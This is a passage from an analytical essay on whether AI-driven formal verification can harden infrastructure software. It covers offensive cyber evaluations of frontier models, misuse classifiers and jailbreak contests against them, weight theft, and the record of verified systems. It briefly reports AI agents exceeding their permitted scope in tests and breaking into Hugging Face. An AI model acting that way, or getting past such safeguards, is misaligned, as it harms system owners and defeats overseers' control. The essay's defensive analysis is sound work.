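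An SMT solver cannot operate on a network, although an attacker could build one into a larger tool. Nobody seems to have tested whether AlphaProof or Leanstral can carry out attacks. The case that they are harmless is weaker for Leanstral 1.5, because its training included editing files and running shell commands, which are also useful to an intruder.

### What general models could do in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and says it didn't explicitly train the model to attack computers. According to the company, the model's cyber abilities came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and the same improvements made it better at both fixing and exploiting vulnerabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes Anthropic's claim that engineers "with no formal security training" could ask for an exploit in the evening and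 find a working one the next morning.

This supports Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars more strongly than the provers' results do, since the developers got a dangerous skill they hadn't specifically trained. But the model had learned from a huge range of material, so its history doesn't show that a system trained only to prove theorems would acquire the same skill.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it.

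AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The April version had failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

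These simulations were easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network at the start, nobody tried to stop it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had been given network access, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos 5, which followed in June, also completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts but failed at Cooling Tower. No model AISI had tested could finish a newer simulation with some basic defences, though Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which is for models that can help with known methods of attack but still need people to carry out large operations. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity,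 the first of its models to reach that level. The companies use different scales, so we can't tell from the ratings alone how much more dangerous Astra is.

### The prover and the attacker can be the same model

Fable 5, the model behind the AWS prover, has the same weights (the numbers set in training) as Mythos 5. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and Fable 5 to everyone else, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic continued this arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which AWS (2026) also describes as the same underlying model.

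Fable's cyber safeguards consist mainly of two systems that detect misuse. The first checks the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns and passes anything it flags to a separate AI model, whose output helps determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. In a test of exploit development, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic says that because of these safeguards, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, even though the underlying model is much more capable.

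So one of the strongest provers described so far has general skills, even though its use is narrow. Another leading prover, Aleph, also uses standard general language models, according to its maker, Logical Intelligence. A thief who copied Fable's weights would get the abilities of Mythos 5 and could leave out Anthropic's safeguards. The proof checker wouldn't help the thief's targets either, because it protects only people who use the checked software.

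A water company that uses Fable to prove theorems adds little to the world's supply of attack tools, because Anthropic has already built the dangerous model. But the company does have to worry about what the model can reach while working for it, since OpenAI's agents exceeded their permitted scope during tests.

### Are safeguards and restricted access enough?

Anthropic's safeguards seem to make misuse much harder. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete only 5% of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its ordinary safeguards. In a public contest, people tried about 100,000 times to get past safeguards similar to Fable 5's on Opus 4.8. They found ways to complete two tasks, but no universal jailbreak that would unlock most or all of the tasks. However, the contestants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface, which a well-funded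 criminal group would probably want to do.

AISI's expert testers did better, needing only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. Anthropic expects its safeguards to withstand top experts for several days and plans to update the safeguards when somebody gets past them. This may work while the company can monitor how people use its model, but the safeguards have to keep working for as long as the model is available.

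The safeguards can also hinder defenders, because Anthropic blocks some work that has both offensive and defensive uses. An engineer who asks Fable for an input that breaks their own pump controller may get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. EasyProver's benchmark results include refutations, so the safeguards apparently allow at least some formal work of this kind.

Restricted access gets around this by giving trusted defenders the full model first. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the aim is to find and patch problems before users of the next generation of models discover them. CFR puts the number of participants in the dozens. A small water company won't be among them, but it can benefit if the makers of its operating system or controller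 are.

Defenders have only a short head start. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, which would give them roughly 7 to 13 months from the April announcement. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Restrictions on access can also fail before then. SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026) mentions reports that someone gained unauthorised access to the model through an outside supplier. As of late April, Anthropic hadn't named the supplier or explained what went wrong.

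### Can defenders get ahead?

The best reason to expect AI to favour defenders eventually is that a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs, while an attacker has to find them one at a time. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable bugs, and defenders find and fix 90. If an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, independently of the others, their chance of finding at least one is

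1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

Fixing nine-tenths of the bugs has barely helped against this attacker. A proof that the program has no bugs of this kind would reduce the attacker's chance to zero, as long as its assumptions hold. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues more generally for proving that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to patch them. Galois sells formal verification, but the argument doesn't depend on its products.

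The advantage comes only after somebody finishes the proof and installs the verified program. Until then, defenders depend on patches, and a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Cheng and colleagues describe a test in which models received a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch for a known flaw. Mythos Preview was able to run its own code for 21 of the 41 flaws. In a broader test with 898 known vulnerabilities and a two-hour limit, it succeeded on 157, though some security protections were switched off. Developers had already fixed the flaws used in both tests, so these attacks would mainly threaten people who hadn't installed the updates.

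AI can speed up writing a fix without shortening the wait to install it. Suppose a manufacturer takes 60 days to fix a flaw in a pump controller, and the water company can't install the update until scheduled maintenance 90 days later. The company is exposed for 150 days after the flaw is discovered. If AI writes and verifies the fix in one day, the exposure falls to 91 days, but for 90 of them the flaw is public, which leaves plenty of time for an attacker who can build an exploit in two hours.

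AI could also lengthen the backlog of fixes. If a manufacturer's new tools find 40 serious flaws a month and its customers can install fixes for only 25, the backlog will grow by 180 in a year. IAPS warns that faster discovery could create risks across whole systems if repairs don't keep pace. Replacing the controller with a verified one would eventually end the backlog for the kinds of flaw the proof covers, but the same maintenance crews would have to find time to install it.

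Attackers' models improve while defenders wait. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would grow nearly sixfold during a one-year delay. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* therefore recommends that verification projects start with concrete plans for getting the verified code adopted, and that defenders also pursue measures that work sooner and on larger programs.

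## What verified systems have achieved, and how far hardening could reach

Engineers verified several substantial programs by hand before AI could do much of the work. Professional attackers and automated testers have since tried to break some of them, which gives evidence of how well the proofs hold up. The labour those projects took is also a starting point for estimating how much of the world's software anyone could verify.

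### How verified programs have held up

The best-known verified system is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of memory, so a bug there can expose everything else on the computer. In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C. *AI could make formal verification economically viable at scale* (2025) puts its proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code, and 20 person-years of work. The proof now extends to the machine code that the processor runs (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, 2017), so users of that version don't have to trust a compiler. The seL4 team also proved that one program can't read or change another's data without permission.

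The American defence research agency DARPA used seL4 in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). One of its test vehicles was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Before engineers rebuilt its software, professional hackers could take over the helicopter fairly easily. In 2015 the hackers had six weeks to try again, starting with control of one part of the onboard computer system, but they couldn't reach the flight controls.

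Much of the helicopter's software was unverified. The engineers ran ordinary Linux on seL4 and relied on the kernel to isolate it from the flight controls, so roughly 10,000 lines of verified code confined a program of many millions of lines. They also didn't have to guess how the hackers would attack, which *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* presents as the method's main advantage against very intelligent adversaries. But a kernel can only keep programs apart, so if the flight controls are designed to accept commands from the part the hackers hold, they will accept the hackers' commands too.

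CompCert, a verified C compiler, took 6 person-years to prove. Researchers at the University of Utah later tested it and other compilers by generating random C programs, compiling each one with several compilers and looking for results that disagreed. Their 2011 paper "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs. Every other compiler they tested made mistakes while optimising code, but after about six years of processor time they had found no such mistakes in CompCert. They did find errors in the unproved part that reads the source program, and in CompCert's description of one processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

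In 2016, Microsoft Research, the French institute Inria and several universities began Project Everest to replace the software behind secure web connections. The project succeeded with the smaller pieces, and Firefox, the Linux kernel and later Python adopted code from its cryptographic library, HACL\*. Its version of the whole connection protocol, miTLS, took about ten years to develop, but most people still use OpenSSL, which nobody has verified.

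"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems", a 2017 paper by Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues, reports 16 bugs in three verified systems in which several computers cooperate to store data. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong answers. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code connecting the verified part to the network or disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. In one system, for example, the network could deliver the same message twice, which the proof assumed would never happen.

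The bugs in the verified zlib library were in similar places, its archive reader and Lean's runtime. Someone attacking a verified program should therefore look at its edges and assumptions. This still helps defenders greatly, because the edges are much smaller than the whole program and defenders know where to look. Specifications need similar attention. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including a library that Amazon Web Services uses for encryption.

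### From ten thousand lines to forty million

Linux has about 40 million lines of code. The seL4 team verified about 435 lines per person-year, and at that rate verifying Linux would take about 92,000 person-years, or 92 years for a thousand specialists. If a person-year costs $175,000, the total is about $16 billion. A rich government could pay that, but it would struggle to find enough specialists because the work, Kleppmann thinks, requires PhD-level training.

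This may be far too optimistic, because the effort seems to grow faster than the code. The limited data in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggest that proof effort is proportional to the length of the proof, that the proof's length grows with the square of the specification's, and that specifications grow roughly in line with the code. If a reference project of L lines took P person-years, a project of n lines then takes

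P × (n / L)².

With seL4 as the reference, rounded to 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, Linux would take 320 million person-years.

The number of proofs a kernel needs can grow with the square of its size. Suppose a kernel has 50 operations, and its safety depends on 50 facts that must always stay true. Proving that each operation preserves each fact takes 2,500 small proofs. A kernel with twice as many operations and facts needs 10,000. Brookings goes further in *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, saying that applying the most advanced tools became "exponentially more difficult" as software grew more complicated.

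The table shows how much code people could verify in 7,500 person-years, an estimate of the effort that had gone into writing the Linux kernel by 2008. It gives the result both ways, for several assumptions about how much AI multiplies each person's output.

| Speed-up from AI | If effort grows in line with code | If effort grows with the square of code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 million lines | About 194,000 lines |
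| 10 times | 37.5 million lines | About 612,000 lines |
| 100 times | 375 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

If the square law holds, an AI that makes people ten times faster lets them verify only about three times as much code. To verify Linux within the same budget, it would have to make them more than 40,000 times faster.

The square law comes from very little data, though, and much of it is about one kernel. Kernels are a hard case because their parts depend heavily on each other. If engineers could divide 40 million lines into 4,000 parts of 10,000 lines, and each part relied only on a short contract with its neighbours, the proofs would take about 80,000 person-years even without AI. Most existing software wasn't designed around such contracts, so engineers would have to restructure it first. How well AI can restructure software probably matters more than how quickly it can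 prove a single theorem.

Engineers can also protect a system without verifying all of it. The Little Bird engineers got most of their protection from isolating programs from each other, and some other isolation software is short enough to verify. Firecracker, which keeps Amazon's cloud customers apart, has about 50,000 lines of code, and KVM, the part of Linux that does a similar job for several cloud companies, has about 150,000. Even under the square law and with only a tenfold speed-up, the proofs would take about 50 person-years for Firecracker and 450 for KVM. Smaller water companies that rent computers from those clouds could benefit without doing any proofs themselves.

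### What the computing would cost

In *Patching all security relevant open source software*, the pseudonymous writer Niplav roughly estimates what AI would cost for this less demanding job. The median is about $1.9 billion, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. The mean is about $140 billion because there is a small chance of enormous costs. Niplav thinks the estimate is too low, since it leaves out human reviewers, test equipment and flaws that appear only when several programs interact.

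The estimate covers finding and patching vulnerabilities, but not proving that none remain. That should cost more for the same code, and how much more depends largely on how proof length grows with code size. If a line of proof takes 15 tokens, a million tokens cost $25, and each line of code needs 23 lines of proof, writing out a finished proof of Linux would cost about $345,000. If the AI used a thousand tokens on failed attempts and background reading for each one it kept, the cost would rise to $345 million. Under the square law, the proof would have 3.2 trillion lines and cost $1.2 trillion with the same overhead. These prices are invented, but changing the scaling rule alters the total by a factor of several thousand, far more than any likely error in the price of a token.

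Hardening would also need funding. Niplav notes that the EU's Next Generation Internet programme spent about €337 million on open-source software over several years, and that a $600,000 payment by Google for automated testing was notable. A reply to Niplav's post compares the cost with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update cost large companies an estimated $5 billion. By that standard, a couple of billion dollars to prevent similar failures looks cheap. But the person replying, who works full-time on AI-driven verification, doubted that the project would be cost-effective because open-source software is already "pretty hardened". Leanstral found five new bugs in 57 repositories, which suggests that some bugs remained, but doesn't show that finding them was worth billions.

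The best argument that verification can save more time than it takes comes from one person's experience. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how a formal-methods specialist directed a fleet of AI systems, recorded the cost and kept a log of the errors. It concludes that checking everything with a proof kernel made the work faster overall, because AI writes more than anyone could rely on without such checks. That is plausible, and it reverses the old view of verification as an added expense. But the paper doesn't claim that other people would get the same result, and the approach took an expert's time, which most software companies lack.

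### Rewriting is much faster than proving

AI has sped up writing code much more clearly than verifying it. In July 2026, the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, moved 535,496 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day, far more than a human team could write by hand. Suiche reports in *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* that Fable 5 produced a simple Windows-like kernel in Rust after 38 minutes of active work. The project grew over the next eight days, mostly with Opus 4.8, until it could load real Windows drivers.

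Neither was a proof of correctness. Proving Bun correct would have taken about 1,200 person-years at seL4's rate, or about 57,000 under the square law. Translating a program into Rust can also introduce mistakes that the old version didn't have, and tests may miss them.

Rewriting a program in Rust can still make it much safer. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes about 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors. Rust's compiler enforces rules that prevent these errors, except where a programmer deliberately switches some of the rules off. Researchers have proved that the rules prevent memory errors, but not that the compiler enforces them correctly. A company that rewrote its software in Rust could therefore remove a large share of its vulnerabilities within weeks, without a specification or a prover, and then use proofs only for the most important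 parts. This makes a prover less essential to hardening than the original proposals suggested. But the tools that do the rewriting are general coding models, so this approach doesn't let narrow AI do the hardening.

No comparable verification of widely used software stands out in 2026. The Lean version of zlib probably comes closest, since the original C library has about 55,000 lines and is part of the Linux kernel and many devices, but the Lean version hasn't replaced it. Theorem Labs' 1,276 statements came from a textbook, and the AWS team's came from programming exercises. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a more ambitious project, the ARIA-funded Keystone, which aims to verify software that serves AI models to many customers at once. A flaw in such software could let one customer read another's questions, or shut down a service that businesses and governments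 depend on. Keystone began recently and has no results yet.

### Obstacles that a better prover doesn't remove

Some software is hard to verify because nobody has precisely defined the language it is written in. Banks and governments still depend on COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Each supplier added its own features, so each version needs its own mathematical definition. An attempt in the 1990s covered only 40% of the language. Programs that do several things at once are also hard to verify. The seL4 team's proof covers its kernel on a single processor core, and the multicore version remains unverified. AI might help researchers solve these problems, but they are partly theoretical, so more computing power alone won't solve them.

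#### Hardware

Some attacks exploit the processor and work even against faultless software. In Spectre and Meltdown, a processor starts work before checking whether a program is allowed to do it, and traces of that work reveal secret data. Niplav has the impression that vulnerabilities increasingly involve both hardware and software, and guesses that the most advanced GPUs are much less secure than ordinary processors because fewer researchers have studied them. Software fixes for processor faults often slow the computer down, and some faults have no software fix. A device that can write directly to memory can also bypass a verified kernel unless other hardware prevents it.

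Goldhaber and Omohundro acknowledge in *Provably Safe AI* that replacing insecure hardware will be a much larger project than replacing software. A prover can help design a better chip, but a factory still has to make it and someone has to install it. The controllers in a water plant may have been there for decades, and some may have too little memory to run anything new.

#### People who don't want the new version

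Infrastructure operators often avoid changes because a failed update can stop the service. Adopting verified software also involves more than installing a patch. Programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to use miTLS, because the two libraries offer different functions. Code compiled with CompCert can be slower than code from other compilers, which use unverified optimizations. Firefox's developers had trouble with HACL\* because the generated code didn't match their style. Each time programmers add a feature to a verified program, someone has to update the proof.

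AI could help with all of these, for example by writing an adapter between two sets of functions, tidying generated code or repairing a proof after a change. Verification sometimes makes software faster too. Engineers at AWS found that proofs gave them the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have thought too risky. The harder problem is persuading people to install the replacements an AI prepares. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who may not be able to review large numbers of AI-written changes. They also have good reason to be careful, because an attacker could submit a subtle flaw and call it a security improvement.

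Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, see adoption as the central problem. They say that researchers have known most of the techniques for building secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s, but that these go unused because a multi-trillion-dollar collection of software depends on insecure foundations. They propose growing a secure system inside the existing one until people can switch over, as personal computers gradually displaced mainframes. Cities prepare for earthquakes in a similar way when they require owners to strengthen old buildings during renovations, rather than ordering all of them demolished at once.

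This is sensible if there is plenty of time, but several of the hopes for hardening assume there isn't. Goldhaber and Omohundro expect a major AI-powered attack to create a sudden demand for secure infrastructure, so they want detailed plans ready beforehand. Peterson and her colleagues instead expect people who panic after a disaster to put more effort into familiar methods that don't work, because those count as best practice and anything else looks experimental. It can be hard to respond in time even without a panic. Hackers found vulnerabilities in American voting machines in August 2024, too late for officials to fix them before that year's election.

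The response in 2026 looks more like what Peterson and her colleagues feared, though it has hardly begun. In August, RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) proposed a series of expert meetings, each on a four-to-six-week cycle, to review programmes such as Glasswing and advise infrastructure operators on assessing their software with AI. This would help operators find bugs sooner, but it falls far short of replacing the software that contains them.

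### What would a fully verified world stop?

If all these obstacles disappeared and every important computer ran software with a sound proof and a good specification, an attacker who could only send data over a network would find no bug to exploit. Most of the routes that AI agents used to break into Hugging Face would be gone. To spread to other people's computers, an AI would need the owners' permission, a stolen password or a flaw in the hardware.

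Peterson and her colleagues regard better software for the American power grid as by far their most urgent recommendation. They cite an estimate from Lloyd's, the insurance market, that a cyberattack on the grid could do up to $1 trillion of damage, and they think repairs would take months or possibly years. If verified controllers blocked every command that could destroy a generator, an intruder in the control room's network couldn't destroy one remotely, though someone could still blow one up.

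#### Stolen models

Verified software would also make it harder to steal an AI model over a network, but it is only part of the protection needed. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls against 31 methods of attack. It covers attacks by organised criminals and by a company's own staff, and an employee who has permission to copy the model can steal it without exploiting a software bug.

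To protect against the most capable governments, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* combines formally verified protocols with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. These measures limit connectivity and prevent operators from freely changing the software. Such restrictions may suit a data centre that does one job, but they would be much harder to work under in a laboratory where hundreds of researchers train new models every week.

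Even perfect protection against theft helps only until somebody else builds a similar model. If Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, a developer that keeps its model from being stolen delays its Chinese rivals by roughly that much. The delay could be valuable if defenders used it well, but the dangerous abilities would still spread.

#### Attacks that don't need a bug

If a scammer persuades an operator to open a valve, the software doesn't violate any specification, because the operator has permission to open it. Software can limit the damage by requiring two people to approve dangerous actions or by refusing some actions, but that only helps if somebody foresaw the danger. A saboteur inside the plant can also bypass the computers.

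Verified computers also wouldn't stop someone from using AI to design a biological weapon. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* raised this with Omohundro, who had suggested formalising voting systems and prediction markets. The commenter thought these goals were realistic but too modest to be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro answered that they were a first stage, needed before anyone could build later ones such as hardware that limits how much computing people can use. He had signed a public letter calling for a pause, but he doubted that one would last and thought people would need to do something useful with the extra time. Hardening is easier to defend as preparation for other measures, as in his reply, than as enough on its own.

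The same is true of somebody who builds a dangerous AI on their own machines, which Yudkowsky considers the decisive case. Peterson and her colleagues agree that this will probably happen. Even if the first AGI is locked in an impenetrable box, they expect the knowledge to spread and other people to build and release their own. They conclude that this makes secure computers even more necessary for everyone else, because a released AI can be restrained only by rules that other systems enforce, and those systems must be secure to enforce them. Yudkowsky could accept this and still say that a sufficiently capable AI would win without hacking anything.

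### Preventing a catastrophe, delaying it and making it more expensive

People who disagree about hardening often have different benefits in mind. Hardening prevents a catastrophe if the attacker has no other way to cause it. For example, a verified controller may stop an overseas criminal group that can reach a dam only through its network. Hardening only delays the catastrophe if the attacker can eventually find another route, as when a rival trains the model it couldn't steal. It can also make an attack harder without ruling it out, which may deter a criminal but not a hostile government or an AI with nothing to lose.

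How much verification helps depends on the kind of attack. Suppose 1,000 water companies use the same pump controller, an exploit that works on all of them costs $1 million to develop, and bribing an employee costs $50,000 at each company. Verifying the controller makes no difference to an attacker who wants to poison one town, because a bribe is already cheaper than the exploit. But an attacker who wants to shut down all 1,000 companies would choose the exploit, and verification would force them to spend $50 million on bribes instead and keep 1,000 employees quiet.

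Verified software is therefore most useful against attacks that strike many places at once, which are also the most likely to overwhelm a country's ability to recover. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for securing AI, argues that proofs are worthwhile even though they can't remove every risk, because each verified part leaves an AI agent fewer ways to exploit the system.

AI could weaken this advantage by making persuasion cheap. If an AI could phone employees at all 1,000 companies and deceive one at each for $500 per company, the whole attack would cost $500,000, less than the original exploit. The water companies would then gain little from verified pumps unless they also limited what a single employee can do. They could make the controller reject any chlorine dose outside a safe range, whoever requests it, and a prover could confirm that it always does. But engineers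 who know the water supply have to choose the range, and managers have to accept that nobody can override it in an emergency.
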